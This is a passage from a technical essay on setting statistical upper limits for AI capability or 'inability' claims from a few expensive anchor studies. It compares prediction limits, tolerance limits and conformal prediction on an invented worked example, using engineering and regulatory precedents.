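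To check the method, Daniels and Hughes left out each comparison in turn, fitted the line to the rest and predicted the missing result. All 24 results fell inside their 95% intervals. This is encouraging, but the test was easy to pass. The intervals also had to allow for noise in the omitted trial, and some were very wide. For one comparison with a placebo, the interval ran from a hazard ratio of 0.16 to one of 2.2. If the intervals had exactly 95% coverage and the comparisons were independent, there would be a 29% chance of all 24 results falling inside.

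The same check on the six invented anchors produces one miss, anchor F. The line through the other five has a slope of 0.45 and predicts an outcome of 30.5 at F's score of 70, with a 95% prediction limit of 37.7. F's actual outcome was 41. The limit was still above the threshold of 36, so the evaluator would not have wrongly cleared F. One miss in six is weak evidence against the method, because at least one miss would occur about a quarter of the time if each limit independently had a 5% chance of being too low. But the miss is on the highest-scoring anchor, and new models are likely to have high scores.

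### Strength tests on a few specimens

Structural engineers use the same formula in the opposite direction, to set a lower limit on strength, because a component weaker than expected is dangerous. Annex D of EN 1990, the European standard for the basis of structural design, gives factors for engineers who have tested only a few specimens. They multiply the relevant factor by the specimens' standard deviation and subtract the result from the average strength to estimate the strength that 95% of components should exceed.

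For three specimens, when the variability is not known beforehand, the factor is 3.37. This equals t × √(1 + 1/n), with n = 3 and a t value of 2.92 for 2 degrees of freedom. The term 1/n replaces h because the engineers estimate an average, not a line. The factor is 2.18 for six specimens and 1.64 for a very large number. For the invented model it is 2.32, which is higher than 2.18 mainly because fitting a slope uses up another degree of freedom.

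The standard has a second set of factors for cases where engineers already know the scatter from earlier experience. With three specimens, that factor is only about 1.9, so most of the penalty for having few specimens comes from not knowing the scatter. An AI evaluator who knew from other evidence that the true scatter was 4.06 could replace 2.132 with 1.645 and lower the limit from 33.4 to 31.3. Engineers can draw on long production records, but there is no comparable record for the outcomes of uplift studies.

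### Emission limits from three test runs

The United States Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has used prediction limits in binding rules, and opponents have challenged them in court. Under the Clean Air Act, the EPA must base certain emission limits on what the cleanest existing plants achieve. For large groups of existing plants, this means the average of the best-performing 12%. The data usually come from stack tests, each with three runs of a few hours. Emissions vary with fuel and operating conditions, so even a clean plant would often exceed its own measured average.

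The EPA therefore adds an allowance for variation, which it calls the upper prediction limit. For normally distributed data, the formula is

upper prediction limit = mean + t × s × √(1/n + 1/m).

Here n is the number of runs in the data, and m is the number of runs that inspectors will average in a future compliance test, usually three. When m is 1, this is the ordinary prediction limit for a single new observation. The EPA normally uses a level of 99%.

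A high limit is lenient in this setting because it permits more pollution, so environmental groups criticized the method for producing limits that were too high. In an inability claim, a high limit is strict, so the developer would be the one with reason to complain. Both disputes are about whether a formula can give a sensible answer from very little data.

The first major challenge concerned sewage sludge incinerators. In *National Association of Clean Water Agencies v. Environmental Protection Agency* (Sentelle, 2013), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the method might be lawful but that the EPA had not explained it adequately. The judges were "hesitant to rubber-stamp EPA's invocation of statistics". They left the standards in force and sent the question back to the agency.

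They were particularly troubled that the formula had produced a higher sulphur dioxide limit for the best single incinerator than for a larger group. The single incinerator's measurements ranged from 0.31 to 2.26, while the group's ranged from 0.31 to 40.32. The EPA replied that a smaller dataset may have greater variability and so a higher limit. Sentelle answered that if the limit depended that much on the size of the dataset, the EPA had to explain why it was still accurate for a small one.

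The court also questioned whether the data were representative. At one group of incinerators, the average lead content of the sludge was almost twice as high in July as in January. Tests in January might be a poor guide to lead levels in July, and no multiple of their standard deviation would necessarily cover the difference. The judges put the burden of proof on the EPA, which wanted to rely on the limited data.

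EPA staff wrote a set of rules for small datasets. Parker and Shrager (2014), in *Approach for Applying the Upper Prediction Limit to Limited Datasets*, traced one of the two anomalies in the incinerator rule to having only two data points, and the other to the agency's use of an unsuitable formula for skewed data. They listed the t values for a one-sided 99% limit, which the table below combines with √(1/n + 1/3).

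| Test runs (n) | t value (99%) | Standard deviations added to the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31.82 | 29.0 |
| 3 | 6.96 | 5.7 |
| 4 | 4.54 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 3.36 | 2.4 |

With two runs, the t value dominates the calculation. Parker and Shrager ruled out the method for fewer than three runs and classed three to six as a limited dataset that needs further checks. Fitting a line uses one more degree of freedom than estimating a mean, so the equivalent minimum for an inability claim is four anchors, and four to seven would count as limited. The worked example falls in that range.

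The further checks include the shape of the distribution, the choice of formula and the size of the variance. In a proposed rule for furnaces that produce metal alloys, one furnace had average emissions about 22% lower than another's, but its results varied far more. The formula gave a limit of 132.8 for that furnace and 71.7 for the steadier one. The EPA judged the steadier furnace the better performer and based the limit on it.

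Parker and Shrager also allow the agency to lower the confidence level from 99% to 95% or 90% when a limit seems unreasonably high. This makes the rule stricter for emissions, but it would make the rule more lenient for an inability claim. The invented model fails at 99% and passes at 95%, so a developer who could choose the level after seeing the result could choose one that lets the model pass.

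The D.C. Circuit accepted the method in general in *American Chemistry Council v. EPA* (2016), which concerned boilers and other incinerators. The court found that the EPA had explained in a new memorandum why the limit was a reasonable estimate of what the best plants achieve, and it deferred to the agency's technical judgement. It expressly left open whether the method was accurate for small datasets.

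The memorandum did not settle what the limit applied to. According to the D.C. Circuit, the EPA described it both as a level that it was 99% confident the average source achieved over the long term and as a level that a source would stay below in 99 of 100 performance tests. The first description fits a confidence limit on an average, and the second is closer to a prediction limit. The formula matches the second, because the term 1/m allows for variation in one future test and would be unnecessary for a long-run average. With the 63 sulphur dioxide runs the EPA had in the earlier incinerator case, the prediction limit is about 1.4 standard deviations above the mean, whereas a confidence limit would be only 0.3 above it. An AI developer who confused the two descriptions could make the opposite mistake by calculating the confidence limit and presenting it as a bound on one model.

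Small datasets came up again in a case about brick and ceramic kilns. The D.C. Circuit (2018) decided that the EPA had adequately explained why it could use the method with as few as three data points, provided it made further checks. The judges upheld the limits that came directly from the formula. They objected to five limits for brick kilns that the EPA had adjusted because the formula's results looked unreasonable. For two of these limits, the agency had replaced the best-performing kiln with the second best. The court accepted the EPA's general reasons for adjusting limits but found its explanations of the individual choices too cursory.

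An evaluator with few anchors will also be tempted to drop outliers. Dropping anchor F as an outlier would lower the prediction for the invented model from 24 to 21.5 and the prediction limit from 33.4 to 27.2. The invented model would appear safer almost entirely because the evaluator had removed the one anchor that was more dangerous than its proxy score suggested.

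## The case for a tolerance limit that covers most models

A tolerance limit is an upper limit that, with stated confidence, lies above the outcomes of a stated share of models with a given cheap score. Statisticians call this share the limit's content. A 95/95 limit has a content of at least 95% with 95% confidence. This means that if the evaluator repeated the procedure with many new sets of anchors, at least 95% of the resulting limits would lie above the outcomes of at least 95% of models with that score.

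A 95% prediction limit covers 95% of models only on average over all possible sets of anchors. The confidence level of a tolerance limit controls how often the limit covers a smaller share of models than intended.

### A confidence limit for a high percentile

At least 95% of models lie below a limit exactly when the limit is at or above the 95th percentile of their outcomes. An upper tolerance limit is therefore an upper confidence limit for a high percentile. The confidence limit of 27.7 was for the average outcome at a score of 50. With normal errors, the 95th percentile is 1.645σ above that average, where σ is the true scatter. If the fitted line and the estimated scatter were exactly right, the 95th percentile would be 30.7, the same as the prediction limit with unlimited anchors.

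The evaluator has to allow for errors in both the line and the scatter. The scatter is the bigger problem, because the distance to the new target is itself a multiple of σ. With 4 degrees of freedom, the estimate s falls below 42% of the true scatter in one of every twenty sets of anchors. In those sets, the evaluator would have to add at least 3.9 times s to the true line to reach the 95th percentile. The exact formula also allows for the uncertain height of the line:

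tolerance limit = prediction + k × s,

k = √h × (95th percentile of a noncentral t distribution).

The ordinary t distribution describes an error that averages zero, divided by an estimate of its standard deviation. In a noncentral t distribution, the numerator has a nonzero average. Here the numerator is the distance from the fitted line up to the true 95th percentile, which averages 1.645 × σ. The line's height has a standard error of σ × √h, so the noncentrality, which is the average distance measured in standard errors, is 1.645/√h.

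For the invented model, √h is 0.425 and the noncentrality is 1.645/0.425 = 3.87. With 4 degrees of freedom, the 95th percentile of the noncentral t distribution is about 9.83. This gives k = 0.425 × 9.83 = 4.18, and the 95/95 limit is 24 + 4.18 × 4.06 = 41.0. This is above the harm threshold of 36, so the claim that passed with the confidence and prediction limits now fails.

The evaluator can still make a weaker claim from the same anchors. They can be 95% confident that at least 86% of models scoring 50 have outcomes below 36, or about 85% confident that at least 95% of them do. The 95/95 limit of 41.0 is very cautious for a single further model, whose outcome would fall below such a limit in about 99.1% of repetitions, so it is almost the same as the 99% prediction limit of 40.5.

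### One set of anchors for many releases

The best reason to require a tolerance limit that covers most models is that evaluators will reuse their anchors, so the same six may support claims about many later models. If those six happen to lie unusually close to a line, or the line is too low, every limit based on them will be too low.

Under the normal model, the 95% prediction limit at a score of 50 covers fewer than 95% of models in about 29% of anchor sets. In the worst 5% of sets, it covers fewer than 78%. A developer could not tell from the six anchors that they had one of these worst sets. If they then released 20 models scoring 50, an average of more than four would exceed the limit, instead of the expected one.

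The prediction limit's guarantee still holds in this case, because higher limits from other anchor sets bring the average coverage back to 95%. But the evaluator has only one anchor set, and the higher limits that other sets would have given don't protect the people exposed to the developer's models.

This argument is much weaker if the anchors aren't reused. If each release had its own new anchors, the lucky and unlucky sets would average out, and about 95% of the models would fall below their prediction limits. A developer who plans only one release also has less reason to accept a more conservative tolerance limit, since the prediction limit's 5% risk of error already includes the risk of an unlucky set.

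Even when a 95/95 tolerance limit succeeds, up to one model in 20 may exceed it. A developer who wants to cover all of five planned models can use the 99% prediction limit described earlier, but would need a higher limit to cover a sixth as well. The tolerance limit stays the same no matter how many models with that score follow.

### Covering many scores at once

Later models will probably have different scores. Ghasemi Hamed, Serrurier and Durand (2014) explain in *Predictive Interval Models for Non-parametric Regression* that a regression tolerance interval applies separately at each value of the predictor. If a developer calculates 95/95 limits at scores of 40, 50 and 60, each has 95% confidence on its own, but the confidence that all three hold is lower. It is still higher than for three independent limits, because an underestimate of the scatter affects all of them together.

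A simultaneous tolerance limit is a curve that, with 95% confidence, covers at least 95% of models at every score at once. One cautious way to construct it is to divide the 5% risk of error equally between the line and the scatter. The first half pays for a band that lies above the true line at all scores, and the second for an upper limit on σ. With six anchors, the result is

simultaneous limit = prediction + s × [√(2 × F × h) + 1.645 × √(4/χ²)].

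F is 10.65, the 97.5th percentile of the F distribution with 2 and 4 degrees of freedom. χ² is 0.484, the chi-square point that also gave the upper end of the interval for the true variance. At a score of 50, the two terms in the brackets are 1.96 and 4.73, and the limit is 24 + 4.06 × 6.69 = 51.2. This limit is somewhat higher than necessary, because treating the two errors separately leaves some of the permitted risk unused. Most of the 27 points above the line again come from uncertainty about the scatter.

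This curve is useful when someone publishes a single limit for others to apply to any model. A developer whose models all score close to 50 doesn't need it.

### The nuclear 95/95 criterion

Nuclear engineers have long used 95/95 limits to turn a fitted relation into a safety limit. Water boiling on a fuel rod carries heat away efficiently until the heat flux, the rate at which heat leaves each unit of surface area, reaches a critical value. Heat transfer then drops sharply, and the rod can get hot enough to weaken or melt its metal cladding.

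The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Standard Review Plan* (2007), which guides its staff when they review reactor applications, calls for "at least a 95-percent probability at the 95-percent confidence level" that the hottest rod avoids this transition during normal operation and foreseeable disturbances. The plan is guidance, but applicants who depart from it have to explain why their alternative is acceptable.

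*Credibility Assessment Framework for Critical Boiling Transition Models*, a 2019 draft report by Kaizer, Anzalone and colleagues on the commission's staff, describes how engineers meet the criterion for pressurised-water reactors. They raise the power in a test assembly until sensors register a sudden jump in temperature. They then fit a formula, called a correlation, that predicts the critical heat flux from local conditions such as pressure and flow. Engineers choose the form of the correlation guided by physics and estimate its coefficients from the test data.

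For each test, the engineers divide the measured critical heat flux by the predicted one. If these ratios are normally distributed, their lower 95/95 limit is

mean ratio − k × standard deviation of the ratios,

with k from published tables of tolerance factors. For ratios that are not normal, engineers can use a method that assumes no particular distribution, though it needs at least 59 data points. They take the reciprocal of the lower limit and usually round it up. In operation, the predicted critical heat flux divided by the actual heat flux has to stay above this number everywhere in the core. ABB Combustion Engineering gives a limit of 1.13 for two of its correlations, so the predicted critical value has to be at least 13% higher than the actual heat flux.

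This limit closely resembles one for AI models based on a fixed set of anchors. According to Kaizer and colleagues, the original limit depends only on how well the correlation performs, not on conditions at a particular plant. One set of tests can therefore support many later decisions, but an unlucky set would affect them all.

Nuclear engineers have far more data, however. The correlation in *DCHF-1* (Mitry, 1987) is based on 1,004 data points from 22 test sections, and an Exxon Nuclear correlation that the NRC reviewed is based on 714 points from 14 test series. With 1,004 independent points, k is about 1.73, so the extra confidence adds little to the 1.645 that would apply with unlimited data. With six anchors, it raises k to 4.18.

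Points from the same test series may share errors, so 1,004 points may provide less information than 1,004 independent ones would. Kaizer and colleagues want engineers to check whether results from different kinds of tests can be treated as one population and, if not, to base the limit on the least favourable group. An AI evaluator could do the same if models from one developer consistently had worse outcomes than their scores predicted, but the evaluator could hardly detect such a pattern with six anchors.

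### A-basis and B-basis values in aircraft

Aircraft engineers use lower tolerance limits for the strength of materials. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Material strength properties and material design values* (1964), a rule for US transport aircraft that is still in force, sets two levels. If a load is ultimately carried by a single part whose failure would destroy the component's structural integrity, the design value must assure the material's strength with 99% probability and 95% confidence. If other parts would safely take over the load after a failure, 90% probability with 95% confidence is enough.

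The Department of Defense's *Composite Materials Handbook* (2002), also known as MIL-HDBK-17-1F, calls these the A-basis and B-basis values. It defines the A-basis value as a 95% lower confidence bound on the first percentile of strength, and the B-basis value as the same bound on the tenth percentile. For data that follow a straight line, the handbook gives the noncentral t formula used above, with 1.645 replaced by 2.326 for A-basis values and by 1.282 for B-basis values. CMH-17's *Composite Materials Handbook* (2012) has replaced this edition.

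The invented model fails under all three standards:

| Share of models covered, with 95% confidence | Engineering use | Upper limit at a score of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | B-basis, for redundant parts | 37.7 |
| 95% | Nuclear heat-flux criterion | 41.0 |
| 99% | A-basis, for single parts | 47.2 |

Under the aircraft rule, the share of the population that the limit must cover depends on what happens after a failure. An inability claim does not rely on safeguards, so the argument has no backup if a model turns out to be an exception. This resembles the case of a single part, which suggests using the 99% standard. A developer who also monitors the model's users could argue that 90% is enough, but the safety case would then rest partly on control.

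*Statistical Methods*, a chapter of MIL-HDBK-17-1F, shows how a small sample can make the bound low and hard to reproduce. Its example uses five specimens of a composite with tensile strengths of 226, 227, 226, 232 and 252 thousand pounds per square inch. The mean is 232.6, the standard deviation is 11.13 and the factor for five specimens is 3.407, so the B-basis value is about 195, which is 31 below the weakest specimen. The chapter estimates that another five specimens of the same material could plausibly give a value as low as 180 or as high as 220, and concludes that five are probably too few for a reproducible value.

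The same instability affects the tolerance limit for AI models. If the true scatter were 4.06, the 95/95 limit at a score of 50 would have a standard deviation of about 6 points across sets of six anchors, so two careful evaluators studying the same kind of models could reach opposite conclusions.

### What three data points are worth

Critics can object that, with few anchors, the tolerance limit is so high that it blocks almost every claim. The table compares the 95/95 tolerance factor with the 95% prediction factor for the simplest case, in which the analyst estimates a single average instead of fitting a line. Each factor is the number of standard deviations to add to the average.

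| Observations | 95% prediction factor | 95/95 tolerance factor |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.37 | 7.66 |
| 4 | 2.63 | 5.14 |
| 6 | 2.18 | 3.71 |
| 10 | 1.92 | 2.91 |
| 30 | 1.73 | 2.22 |
| Unlimited | 1.64 | 1.64 |

For a fitted line, four anchors correspond roughly to the row for three. The handbook's formula requires at least three points for a line. With three anchors, the factor at their average score would be about 26, which is too large to support any realistic claim.

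Harmless models would also often fail the test. Suppose the fitted line and the scatter of 4.06 were exactly true. The 95th percentile at a score of 50 would then be 30.7, more than 5 points below the threshold. An evaluator who drew six new anchors would clear a model with this score about 81% of the time using a prediction limit, but only about 27% using a 95/95 limit. A developer whose harmless model failed might restrict a useful product unnecessarily, or replace the statistical argument with a vaguer one that is easier to satisfy.

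Defenders of the tolerance limit answer that the factor should be high because three data points provide so little information. In one of every twenty samples of three, the estimated standard deviation is less than 23% of the true one. To be protected in all but those samples, an analyst has to add more than seven estimated standard deviations to cover a distance of 1.645 true ones. A smaller factor would make it easier to claim that a model falls below the threshold without adding any information.

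The same reply applies to the six anchors. If the true scatter were 7.3 instead of 4.06, 5% of models scoring 50 would have outcomes above 36 even if the line were exactly right. Six anchors from such a population would show a scatter of 4.06 or less about 13% of the time, so an evaluator who insists on 95% confidence can't rule out a scatter of 7.3. The reply is convincing if the claim is meant to cover most models with a given score for years to come, but less so for one release, because the prediction limit already allows for the uncertain scatter.

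More anchors would lower the limit quickly. With two models at each of the six scores, and the same line and estimated scatter, k would fall to about 2.81 and the 95/95 limit to 35.4, so the invented model would pass. Nettles, of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, notes a similar benefit in composites, where testing more specimens leads to a higher design strength. A developer who wants a lower limit therefore has a reason to pay for more studies.

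The gain depends on the new anchors being reasonably independent. Composite specimens from one batch of raw material tend to resemble each other. MIL-HDBK-17-1F recommends twice as many specimens for the same reproducibility, assuming a correlation of one half and three specimens per batch. By that rule, six anchors from two families of three closely related models would count as about three independent ones.

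Outside evidence about the scatter would help even more. If the evaluator knew that σ was 4.06, the factor would be 1.645 × (1 + √h) = 2.34 and the 95/95 limit would be 33.5, well below the threshold. The Department of Defense handbook describes a partial version of this for small samples, in which engineers pool tests from several environmental conditions to estimate the variability but use only the tests from each condition to estimate the average strength there. They first have to check that the variability is similar across conditions and that the material fails in much the same way. An AI evaluator could likewise pool residuals from studies of several related tasks, measured on a common scale, if the scatter was similar for each task.

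The aircraft rule also lets manufacturers use a higher design value if they test a specimen of each item before use and show that the item is strong enough. The equivalent for an AI developer would be to run the expensive study on the new model itself. The claim would then no longer depend on how far other models scatter around a line, but it would still need an upper limit that accounts for the study's sampling error.

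## The case for conformal prediction without an assumed error distribution

The prediction limit of 33.4 and the 95/95 limit of 41.0 both assume that outcomes are normally distributed around the line. Conformal prediction does not need this assumption. It relies on the rank order of past errors, so it works for any error distribution as long as the models are exchangeable. Models are exchangeable if the new one could equally well have appeared anywhere among the anchors, so that the order of the models carries no information.

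### The algorithm and why it works

The simplest version, split conformal prediction, starts from a prediction rule that the evaluator chose without using the outcomes of the calibration points, which here are the anchors. The rule could come from an earlier group of models, or from experts who published a formula before the studies began. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give a general recipe. For a one-sided upper limit it becomes:

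1. Fix the prediction rule.
2. For each of the n calibration points, subtract the predicted outcome from the actual one. Keep the sign, because the limit is one-sided.
3. Sort these residuals from lowest to highest.
4. Choose an error rate α, such as 0.05 for a 95% limit, and find the residual with rank k = ceil((n + 1)(1 − α)), where "ceil" means rounding up to a whole number.
5. Add that residual to the prediction for the new model. If k is larger than n, the limit is infinite. For an outcome measured as a percentage, this means 100.

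Suppose an evaluator had written down the line y = 0.6x − 6 before anyone studied the six anchors. The sorted residuals are −4, −4, 0, 0, 3 and 5. The line predicts 24 for the invented model, so adding the largest residual gives a limit of 24 + 5 = 29.

Such a limit holds when the new model's unknown residual is no larger than the k-th smallest of the other six, which means its rank among all seven is k or lower. If the seven models are exchangeable and there are no ties, the new residual is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 7, so the limit holds with probability k/7, or k/(n + 1) in general. Rounding k up makes this probability at least 1 − α, and ties can only raise it. With k = 6, the limit of 29 holds with probability 6/7, or 85.7%.

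*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) proves the result in several ways and leaves the version with signed residuals as an exercise. The proof does not require the prediction rule to be accurate. If the evaluator had predicted an outcome of 21 for every model, the largest residual would be 20, for anchor F, and the limit would be 41. That limit is just as valid as 29, but it is above the harm threshold of 36. A poor rule can therefore prevent the developer from claiming that the model falls below the threshold, whereas the normal formula can give a limit that is too low if the true relation is curved.

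### What six residuals cannot reveal

The best argument for conformal prediction is that it doesn't assume normally distributed errors, an assumption nobody can check with six residuals. Suppose that one model in ten helps novices far more than its cheap score indicates, and that the other nine scatter normally. About 53% of sets of six anchors would contain no exceptional model (0.9^6 = 0.53), and no statistical test could detect a group that is absent from the data. A 95% prediction limit that assumes normality, computed from such a set, would cover 95% of the ordinary models on average but none of the exceptional ones. It would therefore cover about 86% of all models, and the risk of error would be almost three times the stated 5%.

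The conformal limit would not protect people better in those sets, because it would usually be lower than the prediction limit and so cover even fewer models. Its advantage is that its stated level of 85.7% is correct on average over all sets of anchors, whether or not the exceptional group exists.

### The price of having six anchors

A 95% limit from six anchors needs the residual with rank ceil(7 × 0.95) = 7, but there are only six residuals. The limit is therefore infinite, however closely the anchors follow the line. A finite 95% limit needs at least 19 anchors, because 19/20 is exactly 95%. A finite 90% limit needs at least 9, and a finite 99% limit needs at least 99.

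At the 85.7% level, the normal formula gives a prediction limit of 29.4, almost the same as the conformal limit of 29. The normal formula also gives limits of 33.4 at 95% and 40.5 at 99%, by assuming that the errors follow a normal curve beyond the largest one observed. Conformal prediction makes no assumption about that region, so it cannot extrapolate to those higher levels.

Nineteen separate trials at the price of Active Site's would cost about 36 million US dollars. A developer with six anchors has to either accept a one-in-seven risk of error or make an assumption about models unlike any studied so far.

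### When the anchors also fit the line

In the worked example, the evaluator fitted the line to the same six anchors, so their residuals cannot be used in the ranking. Least squares minimises the anchors' squared residuals without taking the new model into account. The six squared residuals average 66/6 = 11, whereas the estimated variance of the new model's distance from the fitted line is 16.5 × 1.181 = 19.5. The new residual is therefore likely to be larger than the others, and the seven are not exchangeable. If the formula used five benchmark scores, every anchor residual would be zero and the limit would equal the prediction.

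Splitting the anchors avoids this. Suppose a random draw assigns A, C and E to fitting and B, D and F to calibration. The line fitted to A, C and E has a slope of 0.5 and predicts 21.7 for the new model. The largest calibration residual is 9.3, so the limit is 31.0. But three calibration points support a level of only 75%. Swapping the two groups would have given a limit of 25.5. An evaluator who tried both splits and reported the lower limit would lose the guarantee.

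Full conformal prediction uses all six anchors for both purposes. The evaluator picks a trial outcome for the new model, adds that point to the data, and fits the line to all seven points. The new model now affects the line in the same way as the anchors, so the seven residuals are exchangeable when the trial outcome is the true one. The evaluator keeps the trial outcome unless the new model's residual is the largest, then repeats this for other outcomes. In the worked example, the highest outcome kept is 28.8.

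The procedure also shows why the evaluator can't get more confidence. If the trial outcome is 36, the new model's residual is the largest of the seven. The p-value against that outcome is the share of the seven residuals that are at least that large, which is 1/7. An outcome of 99 would also give 1/7, so the evaluator cannot reject any outcome at the 5% level.

The guarantee is an average over the scores used for prediction as well as over outcomes, so coverage at a particular score can be higher or lower. A fitted line tends to pass closer to points at the ends of the range than to points in the middle, so a model in the middle is more likely to have the largest residual. If the errors were normal with equal spread, the 28.8 limit would therefore cover somewhat fewer than 85.7% of models that score 50, and limits near the ends would cover more. Angelopoulos and colleagues warn about such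 uneven coverage and show that no method can completely rule it out without further assumptions.

Another option is the jackknife+, which Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Predictive inference with the jackknife+*. For each of the six anchors, the evaluator fits the line to the other five and adds the left-out anchor's residual from that line to the line's prediction for the new model. The limit comes from ranking the six sums.

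| Anchor left out | Its residual | Prediction at a score of 50 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0 | 24.0 | 24.0 |
| B | +4.3 | 23.5 | 27.7 |
| C | 0.0 | 24.0 | 24.0 |
| D | −4.9 | 24.9 | 20.0 |
| E | −5.7 | 25.2 | 19.5 |
| F | +10.5 | 21.5 | 32.0 |

The largest sum gives a limit of 32.0. The older jackknife adds the largest residual to the prediction from all six anchors, which gives 24 + 10.5 = 34.5. This limit is more cautious in this example, but the older method has no general guarantee. Barber and colleagues construct cases in which it never covers the new outcome. They also find that its coverage can be extremely poor with least squares when there are nearly as many predictors as observations. Evaluators who want to use several benchmarks with few anchors risk this problem.

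The general guarantee for the jackknife+ is 1 − 2α instead of 1 − α, which would be only 5/7, or 71.4%, for the limit of 32.0. The factor of two comes from hypothetical comparisons between pairs of the seven models. Each comparison fits a line to the other five models, and the model further above the line wins. The new outcome exceeds the limit only if the new model wins enough of these comparisons. Each comparison uses a different line, so the results can be circular, with P beating Q, Q beating R and R beating P. Almost twice as many models can then have a high number of wins as in an ordinary ranking. Barber and colleagues prove that the factor of two cannot be removed in general, although coverage in practice is usually close to 1 − α.

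With six anchors and the largest sum, however, the full 85.7% coverage holds. The new outcome can exceed 32.0 only if the new model wins all six of its contests. At most one of the seven models can win all its contests, because every pair faces each other, so under exchangeability the probability that the new model does so is at most 1/7.

Full conformal prediction gives a limit of 28.8 and the jackknife+ gives 32.0, with the same average guarantee. Both limits are below the threshold, but an evaluator has to choose the method before seeing the results. Neither method raises the level above 85.7%.

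### Coverage with the anchors in hand

The 85.7% is an average over many sets of anchors, like the level of an ordinary prediction limit. The limit computed from one particular set may cover a much smaller share of models.

The share of models below the limit, C, varies with the set of anchors. If the line is fixed in advance and the limit uses the largest of six residuals, C is below some value c only when all six residuals come from the lowest share c of the distribution. For independent models and a continuous error distribution, this has probability c^6, so C follows a Beta(6, 1) distribution. Its average is 6/7, or about 85.7%, which agrees with the rank argument. However, about 40% of sets of six anchors cover a smaller share of models than this average, and about 26% cover less than 80%.

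The evaluator can be 95% sure that the limit of 29 covers at least a share c of models, where c^6 = 0.05. This gives c = 0.607, or only about 61% of models. The confidence that the limit covers at least 95% of them is 1 − 0.95^6, or 26%. Under the normal assumption, the evaluator could be 95% sure that at least 86% of models scoring 50 were below the threshold. Part of the gap arises because the 86% is for a limit of 36 instead of 29, but conformal prediction guarantees no more coverage at 36 than at 29.

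This calculation requires independent anchors from the same population, a stronger condition than exchangeability, and a prediction rule fixed beforehand. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that full conformal prediction has no such guarantee in general. In their contrived example with many data points, a fraction of datasets close to α produces limits that fail for every future case.

A distribution-free 95/95 limit based on the largest residual requires 0.95^n ≤ 0.05, where n is the number of anchors. The left side is 0.051 with 58 anchors and 0.048 with 59, so the minimum is 59. The nuclear engineers' method for ratios that are not normally distributed uses this count. The count goes back to the statistician Samuel Wilks. Angelopoulos and colleagues list his 1941 and 1942 work on tolerance regions among the forerunners of conformal prediction.

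| Share of models to cover | Anchors needed on average over anchor sets | Anchors needed with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 14 |
| 90% | 9 | 29 |
| 95% | 19 | 59 |
| 99% | 99 | 299 |

With the minimum of 59 anchors, the evaluator must also set the limit from the largest residual, even if it comes from one extreme anchor. Using the second-largest residual instead requires 93 anchors for the same guarantee. The middle column's minimum of 19 anchors gives weak protection too, because the evaluator could be 95% sure only that the limit covers at least 85% of models.

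Calibrating separately for different groups of models makes the shortage worse. Angelopoulos and Bates describe this as the way to give each group its own guarantee. If the six anchors were split evenly between two developers, a separate limit for each developer could guarantee at most 75% coverage. For most purposes, Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 calibration points, which typically gives actual coverage between 88% and 92% when the target is 90%.

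### Two papers on small calibration sets

In December 2025, two groups of researchers criticised using the average guarantee with small datasets. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) is about surrogate models in engineering, which are quick approximations of expensive simulations or experiments. Engineers who use these models have a problem similar to the evaluator's, because each calibration point can be expensive and they may want separate limits for different parts of an aircraft.

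In one proposed method, the user chooses a minimum coverage and a confidence level instead of an average coverage. The method then finds the smallest residual that meets both requirements. If that residual is the m-th smallest of n, the coverage follows a Beta(m, n − m + 1) distribution, so the calculation needs no assumption about the shape of the error distribution.

In a simulation of 10,000 calibration sets with 100 points each and a 90% target, about 46% of ordinary conformal predictors covered less than 90% of cases, and about 10% covered less than 86%. The ordinary method uses the 91st smallest error in this case. By the Beta formula, a user who wants 95% confidence of covering at least 90% of cases needs to use the 96th smallest instead.

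With six anchors, the largest residual gives only 47% confidence of covering at least 90% of models, and there is no larger residual to use instead. Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues present their guarantee as useful regardless of the size of the dataset, but they acknowledge in an appendix that any given coverage and confidence require a minimum size. Below that size, the user has to lower either the coverage or the confidence. For an evaluator with six anchors, the method is valuable because it lets them report the result honestly, as 61% coverage with 95% confidence.

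*A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2025) shows the problem on real data. The researchers trained a model on 10,000 images of colon tissue to recognise nine tissue types, two of them associated with cancer. They then used conformal prediction to produce a set of possible types for each new image, aiming to include the correct type 90% of the time. They calibrated the model with many separate sets of between 10 and 200 images and measured the coverage each set achieved.

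Average coverage was above 90%, as guaranteed in theory. But 19% of the sets with 10 images gave coverage below 85%. The Beta distribution gives almost the same figure, 19.7% (0.85^10), because the method has to use the largest of the 10 scores. Coverage below 85% disappeared only when the sets reached 200 images.

Kladny and colleagues object that the average guarantee assumes a fresh calibration set each time, whereas a hospital would calibrate once and then treat many patients. An AI developer who reuses the same anchors is doing the same thing as the hospital. The smallest sets in the experiment had 10 images, so it did not test single-digit numbers directly, but the results at 10 matched the formula closely enough to make its predictions for six believable. Like the argument for tolerance limits, the objection is weaker when a developer makes only one claim.

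### Why no correction removes the counting limits

If exchangeability is the only assumption, no rule that always computes a finite limit from six anchors can guarantee more than 6/7 coverage, or about 86%, so a 95% guarantee is impossible. For any such rule, we can choose six residuals, calculate the limit, and add a seventh residual above it. If the limit depends on the order of the six residuals, we use the highest limit across all orderings. Randomly shuffling the seven residuals among the models makes them exchangeable, and the new model receives the large residual one time in seven, which makes the rule fail.

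A similar argument limits how confident we can be that a bound set from one group of six anchors covers 95% of models. Suppose that slightly more than 5% of models have outcomes far above any bound the rule would set after seeing ordinary residuals. About 73% of sets of six anchors would contain none of these models, and the bounds set from them would cover less than 95% of models. So if the distribution could be anything, no rule using six anchors can guarantee 95% coverage with more than about 27% confidence.

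Outside information can reduce the variation between calibration sets, but it may not remove these limits. In *Moment-Calibrated Conformal Prediction with Side Information*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) give calibration points unequal weights so that their weighted average matches a known quantity, such as the average error in historical records. They prove that, in large samples, coverage then varies no more than under the standard method, and varies less if the known quantity is related to which errors are large.

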